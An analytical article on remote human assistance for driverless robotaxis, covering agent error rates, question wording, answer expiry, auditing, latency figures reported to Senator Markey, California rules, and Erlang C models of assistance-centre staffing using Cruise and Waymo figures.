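Suppose *e* is 2% and the car estimates from its sensors a 90% chance that the signals are active, or odds of 9 to 1 (both numbers are invented). The agent's "no" multiplies these odds by 2/98, which gives 9 to 49, or about a 16% chance that the bus is loading, and that is far too high for the car to proceed. If the car discarded its own estimate and relied only on the agent's error rate, it would put the chance at about 2%.

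Even a 2% chance of active signals may be too high. If the company lets a car pass only when that chance is below 0.5%, one "no" is not enough, even for a car whose own sensors give no indication either way.

### Requiring corroboration

The simplest remedy is to require more support for some replies than for others. One agent's answer is enough to make a car more cautious, for example by telling it that a bus is loading or that a lane is closed. To lift a safety-critical rule, the car needs the answer and other evidence that supports it. This adds some waiting, but only when the reply would lift such a rule.

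A second agent is the obvious source of support, but two people looking at the same video are not fully independent. If low sun hides the lights from one of them, it probably hides them from the other. In the invented example, two independent "no" replies would reduce the chance of active signals from 90% to about 0.4%, just below the threshold. If the second agent is instead wrong half the time when the first is wrong, two "no" replies leave a chance of about 9%, which is not much better than the 16% after one.

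A second agent also makes needless stops more common. If both must agree before the car moves, and each is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that at least one wrongly holds the car rises to almost 4%. The company can consult both at once, which doubles the labour on every such request, or consult the second only after the first says "no", which saves labour but makes the car wait for two replies. Consulting them in sequence seems better for school buses, since a "yes" from the first agent is enough to keep the car stopped.

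A different kind of evidence may be more useful than a second person looking at the same image. A company could require the car to wait until its own cameras have shown the stop arms folded for several seconds. It could also use the time of day, because a school bus standing in a traffic lane at 7:55 on a school morning is probably loading. Koopman points out that online tracking apps show the positions of school buses, and that Waymo could have used them to avoid the buses. A car could also use this data to identify the vehicle in front of it as a bus on its morning route, but not to determine whether the bus's lights are flashing.

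If the car must see the stop arms itself before moving, it will sometimes be unable to, because a truck hides them or dirt covers a lens. It then stays until the bus leaves. If the bus is out of service, someone has to authorise the car to go, which a supervisor could do after a longer look. Such cases should be rare enough for staff to give them the extra attention, but a company would have to count them to be sure.

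### Wording the question

The question in Austin covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus or that its lights were off. An agent who couldn't see any lights might have given the same reply. Separate questions would at least show which part the agent had denied.

The wording also made "No" the answer that released the car. An agent who is tired, has a poor picture or looks at the wrong vehicle will tend to miss any signals and so give the dangerous answer. The company could instead ask, "Can you see that the lights are off and the stop arms are folded?" An agent who cannot see this has to answer no, and the car stays where it is.

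If the question is reversed, a careless yes would release the car, and agents who mostly confirm sound plans may fall into the habit of answering yes. The company can find out which careless answer is more common by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' work. These test scenes take up agents' time, but they also let the company estimate *e*.

Another option is to avoid yes-or-no questions. The agent could choose between "stop arms out", "stop arms folded" and "can't tell", and only "folded" would count towards releasing the car. Or the software could require the agent to mark the folded stop arm on the picture. Marking something is difficult without looking at it, so this should catch many absent-minded replies, though each answer would take a few seconds longer. That delay is acceptable at a school bus but would be wasteful for routine questions about cones.

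No wording helps an agent who looks carefully and is still mistaken. That is why better questions can supplement corroboration but cannot replace it.

### Letting answers expire

An agent's answer can become wrong before the car acts on it, and an expiry time limits this risk. May Mobility wrote in its letter that its system prevents vehicles from executing expired commands, but the company mentioned this as a cybersecurity measure and did not say how soon commands expire.

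The car should measure an answer's age from when the camera recorded the picture that the agent judged. If it measures from the agent's reply, an answer based on a ten-second-old picture counts as new. Certain changes in the scene should also cancel an answer immediately. If an agent says a bus is idle and the bus's lights then begin to flash, the car should discard the answer, however recent it is.

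A short time limit on the human's answer leads to repeated requests. If an answer expires after five seconds but the car needs six to find a gap in traffic, the car has to send another request, and on a busy street it may do so several times. A sensible limit therefore depends on what the request is about, with perhaps a few seconds for a school bus and several minutes for a row of cones.

An expiry time would have made no difference in Austin, where the answer was wrong from the start.

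### Logging and auditing the answers

Logs can help prevent an agent's wrong answer from being repeated, though they can't stop the first one. Aurora starts recording when an agent opens the assistance tool and links the session to that person. May Mobility adds every agent proposal to the vehicle's log and turns badly handled sessions into simulations for training. Tesla audits selected sessions every week. Waymo logs every interaction, samples some for quality, and measures its agents by correctness and handling time. These measures can conflict, because an agent under time pressure has a reason not to rewind the video.

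Random sampling often misses rare mistakes. If agents wrongly lift a rule once in every 500 replies, a random sample of 200 replies will contain no such mistake about two-thirds of the time. Reviewing every reply that released a car from a safety-critical rule, and sampling the rest, would work better. This takes more reviewers, but questions about school buses should be a small share of all requests.

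The log should also contain the car's own estimate from just before the reply. Engineers can then replay past sessions to see which wrong answers a veto would have blocked and how many correct ones it would have blocked, and use the results to set the threshold.

Software could catch some wrong answers without a reviewer. As a car passes a school bus, its side cameras get a much closer view of the stop arms than the agent had. The software could compare that view with the agent's reply and report a mismatch within minutes, instead of leaving the school district to find it on the bus's cameras. The company could then hold every car that meets a school bus until the bus moves off, while staff work out what went wrong.

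## Keeping communication delay and waiting time within limits

An agent's correct answer can still arrive too late, because the scene has changed or the waiting car has been blocking the road. When a car has stopped to ask a question, the network is usually the smallest part of the delay, though Markey's report treats network latency as a safety problem.

### Where the time goes

The total delay is the time it takes for the request and video to reach the centre, an agent to become free, the agent to read the request and decide, the answer to reach the vehicle, and the ADS to make its final check.

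Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds (ms) for its American centres and 250 ms for those abroad. A question and its answer therefore spend roughly 0.3 seconds in transit with an American agent and 0.5 seconds with one overseas. If a typical exchange lasts five seconds, that is 6% or 10% of it.

Cruise gave the most specific figure for its agents' response time. In 2023 a spokesperson told CNBC that "more than 98% of sessions are answered within 3 seconds", according to Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. "Answered" could mean that an agent had picked up the request or that the car had received its reply. The first reading is more plausible, because three seconds is enough to approve a simple plan but leaves very little time to work out a strange junction. Vogt also wrote that some sessions took longer and involved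 guiding the car through tricky situations.

Cruise made this claim just after losing its California permits, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. Vogt also said that Cruise had deliberately overstaffed its small fleet, so the figure reflects a company with agents to spare. Even with that staffing, a session every four to five miles could mean one slow answer every 200 to 250 miles. A fleet driving 10,000 miles a day could have 40 to 50 slow answers a day, and Cruise did not say how long those took.

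Time in the queue lengthens the car's wait but doesn't make the answer more out of date, provided the agent sees live video once the session opens. A car that has queued for a minute can still get an answer based on video a few seconds old. The agent's thinking time, however, both lengthens the wait and makes the answer more out of date. A company therefore needs to track the car's total wait separately from the age of the information behind the answer.

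### The latencies reported to Markey

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked each company for its average and worst-case latency. The table lists the one-way figures from the resulting report. A dash means the report contains no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
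| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Aurora | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – |

These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because Zoox's 333 ms is a worst case and Waymo's 150 ms is a median. The median doesn't show how long the slower half of Waymo's transmissions take. Only May Mobility has both kinds of figure, and its worst case is about four times its typical latency. If the same ratio held at Waymo, its worst cases would be around 0.6 seconds for American centres and one second for those overseas. That is a guess, but it shows that Zoox could easily have the faster connection.

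Motional's two figures probably differ so much because the car sends video and receives only short messages. Neumeier (2019) estimated in *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks* that even remote driving needs at least 3 megabits per second from the car, for three low-resolution cameras, and only 0.25 to the car. Motional's cars typically run with a person on board, and Markey's staff accept that this may change how much latency is tolerable.

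### From delay to distance

The distance a vehicle covers during a delay is its speed multiplied by the delay.

| Delay | Stopped | 10 mph | 25 mph | 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ms | 0 m | 1.1 m | 2.8 m | 7.3 m |
| 300 ms | 0 m | 1.3 m | 3.4 m | 8.7 m |
| 500 ms | 0 m | 2.2 m | 5.6 m | 14.5 m |
| 5 seconds | 0 m | 22 m | 56 m | 145 m |

In remote driving, the total delay from camera to wheels matters because the driver has to correct the car's course continuously. If the car drifts left, the driver sees the drift late and the command to steer right also arrives late, so the car has drifted further before it responds. If the driver then steers harder, the car swings too far right. The same delay does more harm at higher speed because the car travels farther before each correction takes effect.

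A slow reply does not endanger a stopped car that is waiting for advice, because the ADS still chooses when to move. A half-second delay in the reply only makes the car leave half a second later. A car that requests help while moving is also safe from a slow reply, as long as it can brake on its own before it reaches the problem.

Advice to stop is an exception. California requires that a remote assistant be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. If the assistant takes five seconds to notice a danger and send that command, a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres in that time. The command can keep a car away from a fire scene further up the street, but it cannot replace the car's own emergency braking.

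### The research behind 300 milliseconds

Markey's report says that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, citing *Teleoperation* by Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues (2019). The study measured the driving performance and perceived workload of 28 people who drove several scenarios in a simulator at different latencies. People drove worse at about 300 ms, and their confidence in remote driving fell during the study. Latency that varied during a drive did not consistently make performance worse.

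The study is good evidence that delay impairs remote driving, but weaker evidence for a precise limit, because it had few participants and used a simulator, where nobody could be hurt. The experiment measured worse driving, which Markey describes as "dangerous." Neumeier's own 2019 talk gives 300 ms as the tolerable latency and allots 50 ms of it to the sensors and actuators, leaving a maximum of 250 ms for the network.

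The 250 ms appears to cover the full loop from the car to the driver and back, since that calculation includes both the sensors and the actuators, while the companies' figures cover only one direction. A round trip takes about 300 ms with Waymo's American centres, 380 ms at Motional and 500 ms with Waymo's overseas centres, so all three connections would exceed Neumeier's maximum if the agents drove the cars. Comparing one-way latencies with the 300 ms threshold therefore makes the connections look better suited to remote driving than they are.

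Later work has not produced an agreed limit. An experiment with a simulated urban course also found that performance began to decline at a delay of 300 ms, with larger tracking errors and longer completion times. Some other researchers see harm above 170 ms, while others consider 500 ms acceptable for simple tasks at low speed. Delays above 700 ms appear unmanageable. These findings differ partly because the tasks differ. Software can compensate for rising latency by slowing the car. A car at 6 mph travels 1.3 metres during a 500 ms delay, the same distance as a car at 10 mph during a 300 ms delay.

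Remote driving depends on picture quality as well as delay, so Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026), in *Driving Through the Network*, tested 25 people in a simulator with 100 or 300 ms of added latency and video at 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. Remote drivers also can't feel the car accelerate or turn. The German aerospace centre, DLR (2025), has studied whether reproducing those forces helps them. That work has practical use in Germany, where an ordinance has allowed tests of remotely driven vehicles on public roads since 1 December 2025.

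For remote assistance, picture quality probably matters more than speed. A detailed still image of 500 kilobytes takes two seconds to send at 2,000 kilobits per second. A remote driver could not use a picture that old, but it would help an agent decide whether a bus has its stop arms out, as long as live video also shows whether anything has changed since.

Tesla gave Markey neither an average nor a worst-case latency, though its figures would matter most because its agents may drive the cars remotely.

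### When a stopped car still needs a quick answer

The scene around a stopped car can change while the car waits for an agent's reply. The agent might see a police officer wave the car through, but the officer might raise a hand to stop it before the reply arrives. A signal can turn red or a pedestrian can step off the kerb in the same few seconds. The car's sensors will usually detect the pedestrian, and often the signal, but the car may not be able to interpret the officer's gestures, which could be why it asked for help. Most of this risk comes from the seconds the agent spends reading the scene, since little can change during a network delay of 0.15 seconds.

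A stopped car can also cause harm because of where it is standing. Waymo's cars have obstructed firefighters and paramedics and left passengers trapped in potentially dangerous places, according to SFist's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026). If a car blocks an ambulance, every second of the total wait matters, including the time in the queue. Putting the car's request at the front of the queue could save a minute, while moving the agents closer would save a fraction of a second.

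A company therefore needs a way to recognise urgent requests. A siren, flashing lights behind the car or a call from the fire service could raise a request's priority. Priority would not help if every agent were busy with a similar emergency, so the company also needs spare staff.

### Markey's criticism and the companies' reply

Markey argues that "every second — or millisecond — counts" when a vehicle needs guidance in a dangerous situation. He objects that each company has in effect set its own safety threshold, and thinks the worst-case latencies of 500 ms at May Mobility and 333 ms at Zoox may be too long for useful guidance. He also points out that Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher overseas than domestically, although Waymo had argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance.

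The companies reply that their vehicles will reject advice that no longer fits the scene. Several also say that a vehicle will bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it can't reach an agent in time. Markey takes that fallback as an admission that the vehicles depend on timely human help.

The companies have the better argument about short network delays. A car that needed a person's answer within half a second to avoid a crash would be unsafe on any network, because people can rarely assess an unfamiliar street and choose an answer that fast. Waymo's overseas centres add about 0.2 seconds to a complete exchange, which is too little to matter for most requests from a stopped car. A separate and more serious concern is whether overseas agents know American traffic rules well enough.

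Markey's argument about the fallback is stronger, since a car that loses its connection and stops in a bad place can't get remote help to move. The Austin case also exposed a weakness in the promise to reject stale advice. Markey acknowledges in his report that neither research nor any federal standard has established how much latency would make remote assistance dangerous. The companies can't point to such a threshold either, so they should test their systems with deliberately delayed answers and publish the results.

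### What regulators require

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the safety case for driverless testing or deployment must include response times for remote assistance and the average and maximum latency between vehicle and agent. The company must also describe the tests it ran to ensure operations are robust at those latencies.

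The provisions on safety cases and remote assistants set no latency limit, so each company still chooses its own but must now justify it to the regulator. Requiring both an average and a maximum fixes the main flaw in the figures Markey received. A maximum can still mislead, because one car in a tunnel may determine it. The latency that 99% of transmissions stay below would be more informative, especially if the company reported it separately for busy hours and for streets with poor coverage.

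California sets numerical limits for emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying for or renewing a driverless testing permit for vehicles under 10,001 pounds have had to certify that staff who know the vehicle's situation will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. The same limit applies when an official uses the vehicle's voice link. When officials order vehicles out of an area, the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. Applicants must also monitor the connection continuously, using a redundant network, and describe what happens if it degrades or fails.

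The 30-second limit is 100 times as long as the 300 ms that Markey worries about, and it covers only the time taken to answer the call. The person who answers still has to understand the problem and get the car moving. This kind of limit is still more useful for remote assistance because it covers the human part of the delay.

There is no equivalent federal standard. On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on legislation to set latency standards, among other things. In July, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a separate bill to create a 24-hour hotline between first responders and the companies. Waymo supports the bill, according to SFist. A federal latency cap would make sense for remote driving, but a company using remote assistance could meet a 300 ms cap and still leave a car waiting in an intersection for two minutes. A limit on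 the time from request to answer, with a stricter limit for cars that block traffic, would address most of the delay.

### A delay budget for one request

Suppose a car has stopped in a traffic lane because it can't determine which way a row of cones directs it. It sends the question to an agent in an American centre. The time budget below uses Waymo's median latency for the network and assumed values for everything else.

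| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The car prepares the video | 0.10 s | Assumed |
| The request and video reach the centre | 0.15 s | Waymo's median |
| The request waits for an agent | 3.00 s | Assumed, prompted by Cruise's claim |
| The agent reads the scene and decides | 8.00 s | Assumed |
| The answer returns | 0.15 s | Waymo's median |
| The ADS checks the answer | 0.20 s | Assumed |
| **Total** | **11.60 s** | |

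The two network trips take 0.3 seconds, less than 3% of the total, while the queue and the agent account for about 95%. Sending the question overseas would add 0.2 seconds, raising the total to 11.8 seconds. A display that halved the agent's reading time would save four seconds, 20 times the delay added by going overseas.

If the car had asked while approaching at 25 mph, it would have had to ask about 130 metres before the cones to get the answer in time. On a busy night, when the request might wait 60 seconds instead of three, the total delay would rise to 68.6 seconds, and asking early would no longer help much. The car's wait therefore needs a limit, after which something else happens. For example, if the limit were 15 seconds for a car in a traffic lane, the ordinary request would have 3.4 seconds to spare. The busy-night request would reach the limit while still in the queue, and could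 then move to the front while the ADS looked for a better place to stop.

Not counting time in the queue, the answer in this example is based on a picture that is 8.6 seconds old when the ADS finishes its check. That is recent enough for cones, but too old for a school bus if the company has such answers expire after five seconds. The agent could solve this by checking the live picture again before replying. If that took one second, the car would wait 12.6 seconds in all, but the information used for the answer would be only about 1.6 seconds old.

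## Measuring requests and staffing the assistance centre

A car's wait for an answer depends mainly on whether an agent is free. To predict the wait, a company needs to know how often its vehicles request help, how long agents spend on each request and how many agents are on duty. Outsiders have little of this information, and companies' published figures often measure different things.

### What each figure counts

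In an invented example, a fleet drives 1,000 miles at an average of 10 mph and sends 100 requests. The cars resolve 70 of the requests before an agent looks at them. Agents answer the other 30, spending 30 seconds on each. They approve the car's plan in 25 cases and change it in five.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Requests sent | One every 10 miles |
| Requests that an agent answers | One every 33 miles |
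| Answers that change the car's plan | One every 200 miles |
| Share of driving time assisted | 0.25% |

These cars request help once every 10 miles, but a human changes a car's plan only once every 200 miles, so a critic and the company could cite very different figures and both be accurate.

Staffing needs depend on the number of requests that reach an agent and the time each one takes. The number of changed plans better reflects how much the ADS depends on people, but it understates it, because a car that would have stayed put without an approval also depended on the agent. The assisted share of driving time is a poor guide to risk. In the Austin case, the agent's wrong answer was a single word, which would add almost nothing to the count of assisted minutes.

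California's disengagement reports don't measure how often cars request remote assistance, though people sometimes look for those figures there. For years the state required companies testing autonomous cars to report each time a failure or a safety concern ended autonomous driving, typically because a test driver took the wheel. A remote session doesn't end autonomous driving, so a car could request help 200 times in 1,000 miles and still have no disengagements to report.

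### Cruise's figures and the dispute over them

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that workers intervened to help Cruise's cars every 2.5 to 5 miles, and that the company had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. According to Teslarati, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on Hacker News that the newspaper's figure showed how often cars initiated a session. He wrote that the cars resolved many of these sessions before a human looked at anything, and that many others were quick confirmation checks.

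Vogt disputed the word "intervened" more than the number, since Cruise's own figure of a session every four to five miles falls within the newspaper's range. But if those "sessions" included requests that no agent handled, the distance between requests that a person answered was longer, though Cruise did not say by how much.

The company also said, according to a CNBC report cited by Gizmodo, that cars were in a session for 2–4% of their time on the road and that there was typically one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles. Gizmodo concluded that the assistance centre was helping "pretty much all the time", which is true of the centre but misleading about the cars. If 400 cars each need help 3% of the time, agents are helping 12 of them at once on average, although each car drives without help 97% of the time.

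The share of assisted time had apparently risen. GM Authority's *Remote human supervision may be required for autonomous vehicles* (2022) put it at less than 1% of driving time in September 2022. Vogt's later figure of 2–4% may describe harder driving, because Cruise expanded its service during that year and his figure referred to "complex urban environments". The two figures may also be based on different definitions of assistance. Both explanations are more likely than a decline in Cruise's software. Nobody can use the figures to measure a trend without knowing how each defined assistance.

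The staffing figures are easier to reconcile. Vogt said the newspaper's count included other jobs, such as cleaning, charging and maintaining the cars. The newspaper also appears to have counted people employed, whereas Cruise's ratio seems to describe agents on duty. A centre that never closes needs several employees for each desk.

According to May Mobility's letter to Markey, its agents work shifts of eight hours and 15 minutes and spend six hours and 55 minutes of each shift helping vehicles. Over five shifts, that is about 35 hours a week. At that rate, keeping 20 desks occupied for all 168 hours of a week would take roughly 97 employees, before allowing for holidays, illness and training. If Cruise had 400 vehicles and 1.5 workers for each, those agents would be about one in six of its 600 workers, so the newspaper and the company could both have been right.

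### Seven refusals

In 2026, Markey asked each company how many sessions it had per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. He was right to ask for both, because a high request rate means something different if agents nearly always approve the vehicle's plan.

None of the seven companies gave Senator Edward J. Markey a rate for remote assistance requests, according to his office. Waymo argued that competitors could use the data to infer its engineering progress and growth plans. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy. May Mobility replied that its rate was constantly changing and that companies had no standard way to measure it, so the numbers could mislead. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Tesla skipped the question but answered the ones before and after it. Motional and Zoox described how their assistance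 works instead.

May Mobility is right that ranking companies would be meaningless if one counts every request and another counts only those that an agent answers. This is a reason for a regulator to define the measure so that companies can publish comparable figures.

Waymo also argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" to understanding how its ADS performs, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. This is less convincing, because it could publish the number of answered requests alongside the total. Waymo already records request frequency by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Its argument about competitors is more plausible, because a falling request rate would show them how fast the software is improving. A figure published a year late, or only for the whole fleet, would reveal much less.

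Markey sees the request rate as a measure of how autonomous the cars are, and thinks frequent help would undermine the companies' claims. The rate alone can't show this, because a company whose cars request confirmation before every odd manoeuvre would look worse than one whose cars rarely request help and sometimes make mistakes. Publishing only the rate would also give companies a reason to reduce requests, even where their cars should make more. The public would also need at least the number of times assistance changed a car's plan, and preferably the number of serious mistakes cars made without requesting help.

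Waymo told Markey that requests grow more slowly than miles because better software has "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. This gives the direction of the change but not the rate, which could have fallen from one request every two miles to one every four, or from one every 50 to one every 100.

### Waymo's disclosure of February 2026

On 17 February 2026, Waymo published its first staffing figures. About 70 agents, including the Event Response Team, were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week. Waymo had previously kept such numbers confidential, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology*. Earlier that month, Waymo's chief safety officer had declined to tell a congressional hearing how many agents the company employed.

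There are about 43 vehicles per agent, counting every vehicle in the fleet. Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi* gives a ratio of about 41 and concludes that this supports Waymo's claim that software controls the cars the vast majority of the time.

The mileage supports this. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. If the cars average 10 mph, about 2,380 are on the road at a typical moment, and 70 agents helping one car each could assist at most 2.9% of them. At 15 mph, about 1,590 cars would be on the road, and the agents could assist at most 4.4%. At either speed, the cars drive without an agent's help more than 95% of the time.

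Waymo's 43 vehicles per agent is two to three times Cruise's 15 to 20, but the figures may not be comparable. Waymo's includes cars that are parked or charging, and Cruise didn't specify whether its own did. Waymo had 23 to 34 cars on the road per agent, depending on which of the two speeds is assumed. If Cruise counted only cars on the road, Waymo's advantage could be as small as 15%.

The disclosure does not give how often the cars need an agent. Dividing 23,800 miles an hour by 70 agents gives about 340 miles per agent-hour, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how long sessions last and how much of their time agents spend in them. If sessions last 49 seconds and agents are busy 60% of the time, each agent handles 44 sessions an hour, or one every 7.7 miles, though other assumptions give very different answers.

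| Average session | Agents busy 20% of the time | Agents busy 60% | Agents busy 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | One every 4.7 miles | One every 1.6 miles | One every 1.2 miles |
| 49 seconds | One every 23 miles | One every 7.7 miles | One every 5.8 miles |
| 2 minutes | One every 57 miles | One every 19 miles | One every 14 miles |

Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts "only seconds", which might favour the top row. However, the 70 agents include the Event Response Team, whose members may spend a long time on a single collision and answer few routine requests. The table also does not limit the number of requests that cars resolve themselves, since these may take no agent's time.

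The February figures are also becoming outdated. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty when its fleet reached about 4,000 vehicles in the autumn, each would have covered 57 vehicles. At the February ratio, that fleet would have required 93 agents, and the 20,000 vehicles planned for the end of 2027 would require 467. Waymo has not said whether it is adding agents in proportion to its fleet.

Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo keeps even its exact fleet sizes private.

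### From requests to workload

A company that knows its request rate can calculate how many agents it needs. It starts with the offered load, which is the request rate multiplied by the mean session length. If agents receive 60 requests an hour and each request takes two minutes, the offered load is 120 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep two agents continuously busy.

A centre with exactly two agents would still fall further and further behind. Requests arrive irregularly, so the agents sometimes have nothing to do and at other times face several requests at once. They can't use the quiet minutes to answer requests that haven't arrived yet, so the centre needs spare agents.

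The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang solved this problem for telephone exchanges in 1917. The formula now called Erlang C gives the chance *C* that a caller has to wait, using the offered load *a* and the number of agents *N*:

*C* = *X* / (*S* + *X*)

where

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)!

and

*X* = (*a*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*).

Each term in *S* is the relative weight of one state of the centre. The 1 stands for no busy agents, *a* for one busy agent, *a*²/2! for two, and so on up to *N* − 1. *X* is the total weight of the states in which every agent is busy, with or without a queue. *C* is therefore the fraction of time that no agent is free. Because requests arrive at random moments, it is also the chance that a new request has to wait. The formula works only if *N* is greater than *a*, since otherwise the queue keeps growing.

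If the load is 2 and there are three agents, *S* is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and *X* is (8/6) × 3 = 4, so the chance of waiting is 4/9, or 44%. A fourth agent lowers it to 17% and a fifth to 6%.

A company will also want to know how long the wait lasts. If *s* is the mean session length, the chance of waiting longer than a time *t* is

*C* × e^(−(*N* − *a*)*t*/*s*).

The difference *N* − *a* is the centre's spare capacity. While every agent is busy, sessions end faster than new requests arrive, and the more spare capacity the centre has, the faster the queue clears.

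### Cruise's centre as a worked example

Cruise published enough figures in 2023 to test whether they are consistent with each other. The test assumes 400 vehicles on the road, averaging 10 mph. It also uses the midpoints of two ranges Cruise gave, which are one assistance session every 4.5 miles and assistance during 3% of driving time.

At 10 mph, a car takes 27 minutes to cover the 4.5 miles between sessions. It spends 3% of that time in a session, so the average session lasts about 49 seconds. The fleet's 400 cars drive 4,000 miles an hour in total and produce about 889 sessions an hour. At 49 seconds each, those sessions create an offered load of 12 agents, which matches 3% of 400 cars.

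| Agents | Vehicles on the road per agent | Time agents are busy | Chance of waiting | Chance of waiting over 3 seconds | Average wait, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29 | 86% | 48% | 43% | 12 s |
| 16 | 25 | 75% | 20% | 16% | 2.5 s |
| 18 | 22 | 67% | 7.6% | 5.2% | 0.6 s |
| 20 | 20 | 60% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.15 s |

Twenty agents for 400 vehicles is one per 20, the lowest staffing level in the range that Cruise gave. In this model, 20 is also the fewest agents that can answer more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, as Cruise claimed to do. With 19 agents, 2.8% of requests would wait longer.

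Cruise's figures are therefore consistent with one another, but nobody outside the company has checked the session lengths or the number of agents. The fit also depends partly on the assumption that cars need help 3% of the time. At 2%, the load would be eight, and only 0.03% of requests would have to wait with the same 20 agents. At 4%, the load would be 16, and about 26% would wait. Both percentages lie within the range that Cruise gave, so judging a centre requires the load for a particular hour rather than a range for the whole service.

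The average wait in the last column can also mislead. With 20 agents it is only 0.15 seconds because nearly every request gets an agent immediately, but the few requests that do wait are held for six seconds on average.

A centre can cut its load by shortening sessions or reducing requests. If better displays shortened the average session by a quarter, the load would fall from 12 to 9, and 16 agents could meet the same standard instead of 20. Cutting requests by a quarter would have the same effect. Shorter sessions are an improvement only if agents don't make more mistakes.

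### Why large centres need fewer agents per vehicle

Small fleets need surprisingly many agents. The table uses the assumptions of the Cruise example, changing only the number of vehicles, and shows the minimum number of agents needed to answer 98% of requests within three seconds.

| Vehicles on the road | Offered load | Agents needed | Vehicles per agent | Time agents are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
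| 40 | 1.2 | 5 | 8 | 24% |
| 400 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| 4,000 | 120 | 139 | 29 | 86% |

The largest fleet has 100 times as many vehicles as the smallest but needs only about 28 times as many agents. In a large fleet, a burst of requests from some cars tends to coincide with a lull among others. The typical fluctuation in the number of cars needing help is roughly the square root of the load. This is about 1.1 for a load of 1.2, almost as large as the load, but about 11 for a load of 120, or 9% of the load. The spare capacity a centre needs grows with this fluctuation, and therefore more slowly than the fleet.

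Vogt wrote in 2023 that a larger fleet would let Cruise handle bursts of demand with fewer agents per vehicle. Part of the gap between Cruise's ratio and Waymo's could therefore come from fleet size, even if their cars needed help equally often.

A company gets the full benefit of pooling its agents only if any free agent can take any request. Waymo's four centres share work, but its agents can take only the types of request they are certified for. If the 20 agents in the Cruise example worked in two groups of ten, each taking half the requests and unable to help the other, the chance of waiting would rise from 2.4% to 10%. Specialisation may be justified for collisions, despite the higher chance of waiting, because an untrained agent could do serious harm. For routine questions, it makes more sense to train most agents to answer most types.

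Large centres are also more fragile if they use these savings to employ as few agents as possible. If requests rise by 20%, the centre with 20 agents has a load of 14.4, and about 12% of requests have to wait, which is unpleasant but manageable. The centre with 139 agents has a load of 144, which is more than its staff can handle, so the queue grows until requests fall or more agents arrive. A company with a large fleet should therefore keep more agents than the formula gives for an ordinary day.

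### Remote driving needs far more people

Limiting agents to advice has its greatest economic effect on staffing, because an agent who answers questions can leave a car after a few seconds, whereas a remote driver has to stay with it for as long as it needs driving.

*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many remote drivers a fleet of Dutch trucks would need if every trip were driven remotely. In the simulation, a truck requests a driver when it is ready to depart and joins a first-come, first-served queue if none is free. The driver completes the trip and can then take another truck while the first is loading or unloading, so the fleet needs fewer drivers than trucks.

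The fleet never needed more than 0.6 remote drivers per truck to finish its work without delay, and 0.4 was enough if the operator accepted a small delay. The Cruise example needs 0.05 agents per vehicle on the road, between a twelfth and an eighth as many. Robotaxis don't stand idle at loading docks between trips, so driving them remotely all day would probably save less labour than it does with trucks.

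Madadi and colleagues rely on assumptions about a service that doesn't exist yet, including that it would handle 1% of all freight trips, but their method is also useful for robotaxis. They simulated the queue event by event because Erlang's formula doesn't account for trucks departing on delivery schedules or remote drivers having to rest after a set number of hours. A robotaxi company can do the same with its own records by replaying a month of real requests through a simulated centre and counting how many would have waited with 60, 70 or 80 agents.

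### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes a particular spread of session lengths, in which most are short and a few are long. Real sessions may vary more, since an agent may spend two seconds approving a plan and ten minutes guiding a car out of a strange junction. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the predicted average wait by (1 + *c*²)/2, where *c* is the standard deviation of session length divided by its mean. The formula assumes *c* = 1. If *c* is 2, waits are about two and a half times as long as it predicts.

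A different error makes the formula too pessimistic. The formula assumes that every request stays in the queue until an agent takes it, but robotaxis often solve the problem themselves and cancel the request. A company should not rely too heavily on these cancellations to shorten the queue, because the cars that remain are the ones that can't solve their own problems, and they may be in the worst places.

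The formula also assumes a steady request rate, which no taxi service has. If the fleet in the Cruise example sent twice as many requests on a Friday evening as on average, the load would be 24, and 20 agents could not keep up. The company has to calculate the load for each hour and schedule enough agents for the busiest ones. Waymo's figure of about 70 agents "at any given time" suggests steady staffing, though demand surely varies.

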